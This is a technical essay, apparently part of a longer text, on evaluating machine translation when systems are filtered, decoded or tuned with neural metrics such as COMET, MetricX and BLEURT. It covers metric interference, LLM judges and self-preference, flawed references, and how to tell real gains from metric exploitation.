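English to Chinese gave the tidiest results of the four translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested. From English to German, the XCOMET filter raised XCOMET from 62.34 to 64.91 but cut chrF from 50.75 to 39.61, BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. That looks like exploitation, but not very successful, because the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection scored higher on XCOMET, at 70.47. Filtering by a metric does not guarantee a gain on that metric either. From German to English, the MetricX filter worsened the MetricX error score from 4.60 to 5.56.

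The COMETKiwi filter did best on all nine metrics from German to English and from Chinese to English, and on eight of nine from English to German. Its wins over the MetricX-filtered model on MetricX are more convincing than wins on a supposedly neutral metric, because interference may have helped the MetricX-filtered model there. The comparison works best between unrelated metrics, so the wins on MetricX are stronger evidence than those on XCOMET, which comes from the same family as COMETKiwi. However, no human judged these translations.

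The three filters also selected very different data. Two random sets of 80,000 examples from this pool would share about 640. The COMETKiwi and MetricX sets shared roughly 4,800, or 6 percent, while the XCOMET and MetricX sets shared only about 30, far fewer than chance, based on the overlap figures that Pombal and colleagues report. Each filter took only the top 0.8 percent of the pool, and two metrics can agree reasonably well on ordinary translations while giving their highest scores to almost entirely different examples.

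### An exercise in data selection

de Mello and Takada (2025), in *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide a good case to practice on. They fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters each on examples from a Japanese–English corpus of Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. In one comparison the training sets held 1,000 examples, chosen by COMETKiwi score or by TF-IDF, a formula that favors sentences with unusual words. For LLaMA-7B, the COMETKiwi selection gave a BLEU score of 14.39, against 16.83 with TF-IDF. Its COMET score was 0.7271, against 0.7149. de Mello and Takada take the COMET gains as a sign of better adequacy and fluency. What does the gain for LLaMA-7B prove?

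By itself, the gain of 1.2 points on COMET's 100-point scale is very little evidence of real improvement. The data was selected with COMETKiwi and the result was scored with COMET, which is indirect interference. De Mello and Takada explain that the two metrics typically use the same multilingual encoder, and that developers often train COMETKiwi to reproduce COMET's scores. A model that had only picked up features that both metrics overrate would show the same gain. A gain of this size would be persuasive if no metric had been used to build either system, but the usual conversion into human preferences does not apply here.

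The lower BLEU score is no better as evidence of damage. It was lower than the score of the model trained on examples selected by TF-IDF, and practice on unusual words might have raised that model's score without COMETKiwi selection having lowered the other's. Comparing both models with one trained on 1,000 random examples would have helped to show which had happened. The results for the other three models also make the pattern look less solid. Their COMET scores changed by +0.58, +0.08 and −0.13 points, and their BLEU scores by −0.21, +0.04 and −0.86. All runs used one random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

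With 10,000 examples, where there was a random baseline, COMETKiwi selection beat it on both metrics for LLaMA-7B. For translation into English, BLEU rose from 13.73 to 25.91 and COMET from 0.6050 to 0.7105. The BLEU gain is more useful because BLEU has no connection to the filter. But the same table lists identical scores for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B under random selection, and again under COMETKiwi selection. That is hardly possible for two separately trained models and suggests a copying error. I would conclude that COMETKiwi selection may well help, based on the BLEU gain rather than the COMET gain.

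### When a metric picks the translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) studied direct interference by selecting translations with one metric at a time and comparing how the various metrics scored each set. As expected, every metric gave high scores to its own selections. The neural metrics also gave high scores to translations selected with other neural metrics, while lexical scores fell.

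Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 candidates. From English to German, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised COMET from 84.90 to 85.20 and XCOMET from 86.45 to 87.09, and improved MetricX from 1.71 to 1.44, while BLEU fell from 42.61 to 39.29. In three of the four directions, every neural metric improved whether decoding used COMET or BLEURT. The exception was English to Chinese, where COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when decoding used the other.

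On these scores alone, the neural metrics might be right and BLEU wrong, so Kovacs and colleagues also had human annotators judge the translations. The annotators did not rate translations selected with a single metric above greedy decoding, even though a whole group of neural metrics had scored them higher. They did rate translations selected with an ensemble of metrics above greedy decoding.

Selecting translations with a single metric did better in an earlier human evaluation. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) found that MBR decoding with BLEURT significantly improved translations over beam search, the standard method of searching for a highly probable output. The two results can both be true, because as translation models improve, their default output leaves less room for selection to improve it, and metric error probably makes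 up more of the measured gain.

An ensemble can, for example, rank the candidates by each metric and choose the one with the best average rank. The statistical model from the previous section shows why this might work. Suppose each of $k$ metrics equals quality plus an error of variance 1, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. When a developer selects on the average of the metrics, the share of the gain that is real quality is

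$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho + (1-\rho)/k}$$

For one metric, this is 50 percent. Five metrics with independent errors raise it to 83 percent, but five with errors correlated at $\rho = 0.6$ raise it only to 60 percent, and adding more such metrics cannot raise it above 62.5 percent. Adding another metric closely related to COMET to the ensemble therefore helps very little.

A lexical metric can contribute much more. In the earlier example, the optimized metric was $Q + S$ and the lexical metric was $Q - 1.5S$. Their average is $Q - 0.25S$, which correlates 0.97 with quality, compared with 0.71 and 0.55 for the two metrics separately. Real errors will rarely cancel this well, but the example shows that a mediocre metric can be valuable in an ensemble if its errors are opposite to those of the other metrics.

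When a decoder selects outputs using an ensemble of metrics, every metric in the ensemble becomes an optimized metric. If the ensemble includes chrF, a chrF score close to that of greedy decoding is partly a result of the selection, so it no longer provides independent confirmation. A team that puts all of its best metrics into the decoder will need human judges for the evaluation.

### How far a different metric helps

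The common advice is to evaluate with a metric that played no part in the tuning. The 2024 WMT competition in effect tested this advice. The Tower-v2 entry used MBR decoding with COMET, while the organizers' preliminary ranking, AutoRank, combined MetricX-XL and COMETKiwi-XL, so it followed the advice as stated. Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

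Pombal and colleagues then used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric compared Tower-v2 with its competitors. For each pair of systems, they calculated the p-value for one beating the other, first from the metric's scores and then from the human scores. They subtracted the difference between the two p-values from one and averaged the results across pairs. A metric whose p-values always matched the human ones would score 1.

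| Metric | Tower-v2 against all competitors | Tower-v2 against the strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used in the decoding) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Replacing COMET with another neural metric brought no improvement. In most language pairs the neural metrics were almost equally accurate, presumably because each ranked Tower-v2 ahead with almost complete confidence. Four favorable metrics therefore provided little more evidence than one. The least related metric, chrF, was also by far the least accurate. Combining chrF with the three held-out neural metrics in AutoRank gave 0.820, which was also no improvement.

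Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tried the advice while varying the amount of selection in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, kept the one with the highest COMETKiwi score, and evaluated it with several other metrics, including COMET, XCOMET and MetricX. On six well-resourced language pairs, scores on the neural metrics kept improving as the number of candidates grew. Scores on BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

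Four bilingual annotators settled the matter for English to Japanese, using the ESA protocol on 50 segments per model:

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The neural metrics were right about the direction. All five models improved, the smaller ones by a lot, though fifty segments is a small sample. Kovacs and colleagues found no benefit from single-metric selection, but they compared it against greedy decoding, whereas Tan and colleagues compared against one random sample with only the least likely words ruled out. Some of the improvement in the table probably comes from avoiding bad random samples, which greedy decoding does with much less computation.

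In English-to-Icelandic translation, neural metric scores again rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ scores dropped sharply for every model except the largest. This time the lexical metrics were right, because the selected translations often contained words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. COMETKiwi failed to detect these errors, as did COMET, XCOMET and MetricX, even though the last three could compare the output with a correct Icelandic reference. The advice to use a different metric failed in the kind of case it is meant for, and it may be least reliable for languages in which all neural metrics had little training data.

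A metric related to the one used in tuning can still detect severe damage. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, with a larger COMETKiwi model as the reward, and tested them on English-to-Chinese translation. For the 3B model, BLEU fell from 30.4 to 22.9, but XCOMET also fell, from 70.9 to 69.8, and the MetricX error rose from 3.50 to 3.97. For the 7B model, the metrics disagreed again, with XCOMET rising from 73.6 to 78.0 while BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. Reranking 1,024 candidates from the untrained 7B model gave a higher XCOMET score, 79.1, and left BLEU at 35.4. Training therefore produced a much larger disagreement than reranking did, for a smaller gain in XCOMET.

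### LLM judges

LLM judges are attractive as held-out metrics because they often agree well with people. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), ratings from a Gemini 3 Flash judge had a correlation of at least 0.73 with native speakers' ratings in each of five languages, while the correlations for COMET and chrF++ were between 0.27 and 0.62. Unlike most neural translation metrics, a judge also doesn't need to be trained on human ratings.

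But a judge interferes like any other metric once a developer uses it for selection. Besides Prometheus 2, the earlier example, Pombal and colleagues tested InstructScore, a language model that evaluates text by describing its errors. When InstructScore chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its own score improved from −6.07 to −4.86, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 81.00 and chrF from 49.80 to 47.24. Each judge also scored the other's selections slightly above greedy output, even though COMET and chrF had fallen.

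The reverse test favors COMET. Both judges scored translations chosen with COMET above greedy output, and InstructScore even scored them above those chosen with Prometheus 2. COMET's scores gave no such support to the judges' selections. Both judges date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

A judge that had no part in the tuning can still be related to the model it evaluates. Many researchers worry that judges favor text from their own model family, a bias known as self-preference. *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for translating classical Sanskrit that uses two separate judges. One came from the same Gemma family as the translation models and decided which drafts needed more work. The other, GPT-4o mini, scored each finished translation once and had no influence on the process. Both used a version of MQM that runs from 0 to 100, where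 higher is better.

The Gemma judge gave scores 2 to 7 points higher in all 12 versions of the system. For comparison, the full system beat the simple baseline by only 0.63 points according to GPT-4o mini, so the choice of judge mattered far more to the reported score than the system did. Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret the gap as self-preference. But the Gemma judge might simply be more lenient with everyone. To separate the two, both judges would have to score translations from a second, unrelated family as well. The self-preference of judge A for its own family is then

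$$(A_{\text{own}} - B_{\text{own}}) - (A_{\text{other}} - B_{\text{other}})$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is judge A's average score for its own family's output, $B$ is the second judge, and "other" is output from a family related to neither. A constant difference in leniency cancels out.

Other recent work found less self-preference. *M-GATE* (2026) used a panel of small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to score sentences that had been translated into another language and back. When a judge scored output from its own exact model, the average bias was 0.035, and most of the panel's bias came from the Google judge. *DiscoX* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation scores with human judgments and found no self-preference. Outside translation, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints,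 which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen each set. When the sets were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to the rest, whether or not the labels were true.

A judge from the same family as the model it evaluates is a reason for caution, but probably a smaller problem than using the judge to pick outputs. An evaluator should at least remove model names from what the judge sees. "Family" should include neighboring versions of a model. *FiRE* (2026) tests for self-preference by having judges rate translations from slightly earlier models in their own series, since training may have exposed the judges to similar text. Agreement among several judges is also weak validation, because they may share errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*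 (2026) therefore checks its judges' labels against 500 from the researchers, and tests separately whether an automatic score predicts the researchers' labels or only other models' judgments.

### Grading the candidates

A weak correlation between two metrics is not enough to show that they are independent. Pombal and colleagues report correlations between metrics for translations of the same English passages into Chinese. COMET correlates 0.67 with chrF but only 0.56 with COMETKiwi, a related metric. COMET and chrF both compare the output with the reference, which COMETKiwi doesn't use. Perhaps for the same reason, COMETKiwi correlates more strongly with MetricX-QE, from a different developer, than with COMET. The list of things metrics can share should therefore include inputs as well as data and base models.

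Two good metrics should also correlate because both track quality. The correlation between their errors is what matters, and a team can estimate it from human ratings of some untuned translations. If the metrics correlate $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the human ratings and $\rho_{12}$ with each other, the correlation that remains after accounting for quality is

$$\frac{\rho_{12} - \rho_1\rho_2}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_1^2)(1-\rho_2^2)}}$$

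Two metrics that each correlate 0.5 with human ratings would correlate 0.25 with each other if their errors were independent. If they correlate 0.56 instead, the estimated correlation between their errors is 0.41. Noise in the human ratings makes this estimate too high, because some real quality is counted as shared error. A low estimate doesn't rule out shared errors that tuning could exploit, since tuning can find errors that are rare in ordinary translations.

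For a model tuned with COMETKiwi, the candidates might rank as follows. The grades are rough judgments, and the correlations are the English-to-Chinese ones.

| Held-out candidate | In common with COMETKiwi | Correlation with COMETKiwi | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger COMETKiwi | nearly everything | not reported | almost none |
| COMET, XCOMET | developer, similar ratings and encoder | 0.56, 0.54 | low |
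| MetricX-QE | similar ratings, no reference | 0.62 | low |
| MetricX with reference | similar ratings | 0.52 | moderate |
| BLEURT | human ratings as training data | 0.47 | moderate |
| LLM judge from an uninvolved family | possibly a taste for fluent text | not reported | moderate, after a check against human labels |
| chrF, BLEU | nothing in training | 0.35, 0.34 | high, but low accuracy |

No candidate is both highly accurate and clearly independent, so it makes sense to use at least two, with MetricX or a checked LLM judge for accuracy and chrF for independence. The independence grades depend on which metric the system was tuned on. If the developer had tuned on BLEURT, COMET would be a poor choice because it correlates 0.75 with BLEURT, even though the two metrics come from different developers.

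Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organizers could split metrics into one group for development and another for evaluation, but warn that correlations between the groups would weaken the separation. A single team can do the same by choosing its held-out metrics before tuning starts and computing them only at the end. If the team uses a held-out metric after every run to decide which version to keep, that metric has become part of the tuning.

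## When lexical scores fall and the text improves

A team that tunes to a neural metric and keeps chrF or BLEU as an independent check will often see the neural scores rise and the lexical ones fall. The benign explanation is that the translations got better while moving away from the reference's wording. This is right only if lexical metrics penalize good translations that are worded differently from the reference, and if the references are literal or flawed enough that better translations tend to differ from them. The tuned model's new wording must also be better than its old wording, which no general fact about metrics can establish, because damaged text also matches the reference less.

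### How a better translation can score lower

Scoring a human translation as if a system had written it is one way to test the premise about wording. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* did this for English-to-German news, using two independent human translations. Scored against the other, one of them got a BLEU score of 31.5, while a translation model's ordinary beam search output got 34.3. Yet professional annotators using MQM gave the human translation an error score of 0.39, about a fifth of the model's 2.03. From German to English, the human translation again had a lower BLEU score (29.5 against 33.1), but this time it also had slightly more errors than the model's output.

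Beam search favors common, direct wording, which is also the most likely to appear in a reference. For the German phrase "mit Ansage", beam search produced "with announcement", a word-for-word translation that is wrong. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", which are both correct but would not match each other under a lexical metric.

References are often literal because translators tend to carry over the structure of the source. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) compared BLEU scores with human judgments of 22 systems, using the original WMT reference, a second translation, and paraphrased versions of both. BLEU agreed better with the human judgments when it used a paraphrase than when it used the reference the paraphrase came from. Agreement was highest with the paraphrased WMT reference, so BLEU's poor reputation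 is partly due to the references.

Some references are wrong. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a test item whose reference translates a Chinese idiom about pouring oil on a fire as "Don't fight fire with fire", which means something else. One version of the paper's system correctly wrote "Don't add fuel to the fire". Another wrote the blander "Don't make it worse" and got a slightly higher BLEU score.

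Once a system is better than the human reference, moving closer to the reference is no longer a sign of progress. WMT's annotators mark errors in the reference as if it were another competing system, so we can check how often this happens. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these annotations for 2022 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference had the best error score in five of the six language pairs that could be checked. In 2024, a reference had the best score in none of the three. From English to Spanish, the reference came eighth of 15, with an error score of 0.55 against 0.12 for GPT-4, and the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of 19.

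Between 19 and 87 percent of reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. The upper figure makes the references look worse than they are, because the range partly reflects how strict the annotators were. Many of the errors were also stylistic, and annotators almost never marked those as major.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much bad references can distort a comparison by replacing the names in references with other names and ranking nine translation systems again. Under chrF, 6 to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order, depending on the language, compared with 1 to 3 under MetricX. The test is much harsher than using real references, where wrong names make up only 3 to 15 percent of the errors, but it suggests that some flawed references affect neural metrics less than lexical ones.

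Kim and colleagues' evidence from naturally occurring errors is weaker. They took 288 passages in which one English-to-German reference had no marked errors and scored it against the other reference. The average chrF score was 59.9 where the second reference was also clean and 52.2 where it had errors. But COMETKiwi scores, which don't depend on a reference, were lower too, so the passages with flawed second references were probably harder to begin with. Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with human scores turned negative on the flawed references. It is unclear how to interpret this, because every translation in the test should have had a perfect human score, leaving no variation for chrF to correlate with.

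### Human judges on tuned translations

The known properties of reference translations show that a better translation may score lower on lexical metrics. Human judges have to decide whether tuning produces better translations, and the best-known evidence that it does is now several years old.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and used MBR decoding with several different metrics to choose among them. Professional translators then marked errors in the chosen translations. These are the English-to-German results, where YiSi is an older metric that compares word embeddings and the BLEURT scores come from version 0.2:

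| Output | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing outputs with BLEURT cut the error score by about a fifth, a statistically significant improvement, while BLEU fell by 5 to 9 points. The improvement here was real, and anyone relying on BLEU would have rejected the two best versions of the system.

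The BLEURT gain still overstated the improvement. The version 0.2 selections got a higher BLEURT score than the human translation, even though their error score was more than four times as high. They also lost almost four BLEU points more than the version 0.1 selections without reducing errors any further, so moving further from the reference seems to have brought no benefit. A steady BLEU score didn't rule out worse translations either, since the YiSi selections had practically the same BLEU score as beam search but a higher error score.

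The improvement itself may not carry over to stronger models, since Kovacs and colleagues later found no benefit over greedy decoding.

The other older study, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), tuned the model's weights instead of choosing among its outputs. With BLEURT as the reward, the Japanese-to-English model's BLEURT score rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while its BLEU score fell from 28.81 to 20.75. The German and Russian models each lost a little over one BLEU point. Crowd workers then compared translations without knowing which model had produced them. Three workers voted on each of the 50 comparisons for each language and pair of models.

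The results below combine the workers' judgments for all three languages. Adequacy means that a translation preserves the meaning, and coverage means that it leaves nothing out.

| Comparison with the untuned model | Adequacy: better / worse | Fluency: better / worse | Coverage: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to BLEURT | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| Tuned to BLEU | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |

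Shu and colleagues conclude that tuning to BLEURT improved adequacy and coverage, but the margins are too small to support that. With 150 comparisons, a lead of 6 percentage points in coverage amounts to about nine translations, which could easily be chance. The model tuned to BLEU did at least as well against the same baseline.

BLEU fell by eight points in Japanese to English, but workers voted the translations better about as often as worse (26 percent better and 29 percent worse on adequacy, 22 and 20 on coverage). Most workers could not read the source, so they compared each translation with the reference, which should have favored translations worded like it. The large fall in BLEU was therefore a poor guide to quality, even though the votes do not establish an improvement.

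Shu and colleagues read 40 translations because the two metrics disagreed sharply on them, and judged 25 better than the baseline's, 10 about equal and 5 worse. That is encouraging, but they did the judging themselves. They had also picked cases with unusually large BLEURT gains, so the ratio for ordinary sentences could be quite different.

### The same pattern with worse text

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) noticed a gap between their systems' neural and lexical scores and suspected that the decoder was exploiting flaws in the metrics rather than improving the translations. To check, they asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5 on four datasets, using large models for two and small models for the other two.

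They compared ordinary beam search with four ways of choosing among candidates. One reranked by COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET. Another, tuned reranking, combined four reference-free metrics with the model's own probability, using weights set to maximize COMET. The others were MBR decoding with COMET, and tuned reranking followed by MBR. COMET rose in all 16 comparisons with beam search. The changes in BLEU and in the human rating were these:

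| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE reranking | −6.18 / −0.09 | −3.54 / −0.37 | −1.74 / −0.01 | −2.53 / −0.29 |
| Tuned reranking | −1.75 / +0.05 | −1.44 / +0.03 | +1.04 / +0.22 | +0.48 / +0.13 |
| MBR with COMET | −2.97 / −0.01 | −0.19 / +0.04 | +0.31 / +0.11 | −0.35 / +0.13 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | −1.81 / +0.02 | −0.65 / +0.10 | +0.34 / +0.15 | +0.21 / +0.17 |

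In 11 of the 16 comparisons, COMET rose and BLEU fell. The human rating rose in six of these and fell in five, though two of the falls were only 0.01. In the other five comparisons, COMET, BLEU and the human rating all rose. The comparisons share baselines, so they are not independent, but BLEU still carried some information that COMET did not.

The size of the fall also mattered, as every loss of more than two BLEU points came with a lower human rating. But in the earlier experiment, MBR decoding with BLEURT lost 5 to 9 points and produced fewer errors. A threshold that works for one model, metric and set of references is therefore unlikely to work for another.

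A second evaluation, which used MQM-style error marking on the two large models, confirmed that COMET-QE reranking made translations worse. From English to Russian, it raised COMET from 0.536 to 0.621 but also raised the number of critical errors from 49 to 80. Tuned reranking reduced critical errors to 45 and major errors from 239 to 141. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that, except with tuned reranking, a metric can't reliably rank systems once a decoder has explicitly optimized it.

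The results probably differ because COMET-QE reranking relied on a single metric, and its choices then scored well on COMET, a closely related one. Tuned reranking used several metrics, and the model's probability probably also helped it avoid strange candidates. When neural scores rise and BLEU falls, knowing how the system chose its outputs therefore helps show which explanation is more plausible.

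### Training that pulls the metrics apart, and training that doesn't

Preference optimization gives the same pattern, with an extra clue about its cause. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, studied contrastive preference optimization, a variant of direct preference optimization that drops the frozen copy of the model and adds a term for imitating the better translation:

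$$-\log \sigma\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} \right) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

For each source sentence they had three candidates: one from the model itself, one from GPT-4 and the human reference. Reference-free XCOMET picked the best as $y_w$ and the worst as $y_l$. They then tested the trained model on translation out of English, and repeated the experiment with other candidates:

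| Training | XCOMET | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Imitating the better translation only | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| Preference pairs from all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Preference pairs without the human reference | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| Preference pairs from the model's own outputs | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |

With all three sources, the neural scores rose and chrF fell by almost two points. When the candidates were the model's own translations, XCOMET rose almost as much, but chrF fell by less than half a point. After some adjustment of the pairs, this version reached 92.87 on XCOMET with a chrF of 49.11. Most of the fall in chrF was therefore not needed for the neural gain, which makes it less convincing to explain the fall by saying that the model had learned freer and better wording.

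When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always made the human reference the preferred translation, chrF dropped sharply to 39.81, even though it measures similarity to human references. XCOMET fell to 86.97, and both scores were below the untrained model's. Training the model only to imitate the references caused no such drop. The damage seems to come from contrasting texts of very different origin, which may teach the model to avoid its normal way of writing. No human judged these translations, so the smaller drop in the main experiment could still be harmless. But the sharp drop shows that this kind of training can lower chrF for reasons unrelated to better wording.

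The metrics do not always separate. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, trained a model by reinforcement learning with COMET as the reward and compared it with MBR decoding on the same metric. They used four datasets, two into German and two into French:

| Dataset | Before tuning: BLEU / COMET | Reinforcement learning | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
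| WMT, German | 35.45 / 85.5 | 35.90 / 86.7 | 33.58 / 88.0 |
| WMT, French | 35.62 / 80.5 | 36.62 / 82.2 | 34.89 / 85.0 |
| IWSLT, German | 32.75 / 84.8 | 34.17 / 85.1 | 33.33 / 86.7 |
| IWSLT, French | 41.47 / 84.4 | 44.48 / 85.2 | 39.04 / 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised both metrics every time. MBR decoding raised COMET more, but BLEU fell on three of the four datasets.

Differences in what the two methods did here explain the results better than reinforcement learning being the safer method. Tan and colleagues' results rule that out, because in them reinforcement learning lowered a small model's BLEU score by more than seven points. Here, MBR applied much more pressure, moving COMET by 1.9 to 4.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 for reinforcement learning. The source of the translations also differed, because the trained model used beam search, which favors common wording, while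 MBR chose among 100 random samples.

The most informative result comes from a control in which Ramos and colleagues used BLEU as the reward. COMET rose to 86.8, 82.1, 85.2 and 85.2, almost exactly as much as it did with COMET as the reward. Much of the gain therefore depended little on which metric was the reward. Perhaps the extra training made the model better in ways that would raise the score on any reasonable metric.

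Agreement between BLEU and COMET doesn't prove that the text improved. When COMET was the reward, BLEURT, a neural metric not used in this training, fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all four datasets. Ramos and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across metrics, which overlooks this decline. The falls are small and there was no human evaluation, so it's hard to say which metrics were right.

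### A current example

The innocent explanation is still in regular use. Li and colleagues rely on it for a translation system that decides for itself when to look something up. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on good examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The quality part of the reward was half COMET and half the score of an LLM judge. The last stage had this effect:

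| Model | BLEU | COMET | LLM judge used in the reward | MQM by LLM (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, before | 55.34 | 0.875 | 0.918 | −5.45 |
| English to Chinese, after | 52.37 | 0.888 | 0.939 | −4.58 |
| Chinese to English, before | 24.91 | 0.815 | 0.640 | −3.95 |
| Chinese to English, after | 24.62 | 0.822 | 0.731 | −2.74 |

Li and colleagues say the lower BLEU score is expected because the reward included COMET and the judge but not BLEU. They add that BLEU can undervalue good paraphrases. They are right about the reward, but that does not help distinguish real improvement from metric exploitation. Training that taught the model to exploit COMET and the judge would also have done nothing to keep its BLEU score up.

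Their other evidence is more useful. They rescored the systems with Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2, and both ranked the new system first on every measure. DeepSeek is the more independent judge because the original judge was also a Claude model. In one of their examples, a rival system copied the reference's phrasing but got a term from the game of Go wrong, and scored 68.63 on BLEU. The new system used the right term in a freer sentence and scored 42.94. Such cases prove that the effect exists, but we can't estimate how common it is from examples chosen to illustrate it.

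In a blind human evaluation, twenty native Chinese speakers also marked errors in 32 English-to-Chinese passages. They gave the new system a score of −1.94, against −3.56 for a fine-tuned rival that always looks things up. This supports the claim that the system is good, though 32 passages is a small sample. It explains the fall in BLEU less directly, because the annotators did not see the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The rival is a reasonable stand-in for that earlier model, since their automatic scores are nearly the same, but it also differs from the final system in when it looks things up.

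A direct test would have the same annotators judge the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, on a random sample plus the passages where BLEU fell most. If the fall is harmless, the passages where it was largest should be mostly paraphrases, with no more errors than before. A second test would repeat the training with BLEU as part of the reward. If human judges liked that model just as much and BLEU stayed near 55, the fall was avoidable, as it largely was in the preference optimization experiment.

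BLEU was also of some use in this study. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two other versions, one that never looks anything up and one that always does. From English to Chinese, both scored 49.32 on BLEU, against 52.37 for the version that chooses whether to look things up, and COMET and the LLM judges also ranked that version first. BLEU may be more trustworthy for comparing models trained with the same reward, whose wording has probably shifted in similar ways, than for comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

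### Checking the references

A reader with access to the outputs can start by rescoring them against other good references, which requires no retraining. If BLEU fell because of the wording of the original reference, the drop should shrink or disappear.

The simplest check is to score the old and new outputs against several references, first separately and then together. If the tuned model scores lower than the old one against one translator's reference but higher against another's, the lower score reflects that translator's wording more than the model's quality. If it scores lower against all of them by similar amounts, the drop is less likely to come from a harmless difference in wording, though translators can share a preference for literal phrasing.

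Because of that shared preference, pooling references may not be enough. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* found that scores from combined sets of references agreed with human judgments no better than scores from the single best paraphrased reference. In the earlier postponed-meeting example, the wrong translation kept its score when we added a freer reference because it still matched the literal one. With only the freer reference, the wrong translation scored zero and the correct one still scored 64.3.

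So the next check is to score both systems against paraphrased references alone. Whoever writes the paraphrases should see neither system's output. If a language model writes them, it should be unrelated to the tuned one, or the references may match the tuned model's typical phrasing. BLEU scores are much lower overall against paraphrases, so a two-point gap is not equivalent to the same gap with ordinary references. The most important result is whether the two systems change order.

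Finally, human annotators can rate the references, mixed in with the outputs and unlabeled. Their ratings show whether the tuned model's translations are now better than the references, as the best systems' were in the 2024 WMT data. The evaluator can also use the ratings to split the test set and compute the change in BLEU separately for passages with sound references and passages with flawed ones. Both models translate the same passages, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, unlike in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. If BLEU falls only on passages with flawed references, the drop is probably harmless. If it falls just as much on passages with sound references, those references may still be too literal, and the evaluator can next score the same outputs against paraphrased versions of them.

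## When a translation model exploits its metric

Lexical scores can fall because the model is paraphrasing, which is harmless, or because its translations have become worse in a way the optimized metric misses. In severe cases, the other metrics clearly show the decline, but milder cases look much like a change of wording, and a single training run can progress from mild to severe.

### One hotel review for a third of the test set

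Yan and colleagues tested metrics as training targets by tuning a small translation model to one metric at a time and keeping the version that scored highest on that metric. The table gives the changes for English to German as percentages of the scores before tuning. BERTScore compares word embeddings, BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and UniTE is a neural metric built on the same encoder as COMET.

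| Tuned to | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| BARTScore | +92 | −100 | −177 | −80 | −574 | −397 |
| BLEURT | +15 | −100 | −107 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
| COMET | +13 | −15 | −3 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | +19 | −32 | −12 | 0 | +3 | +19 |

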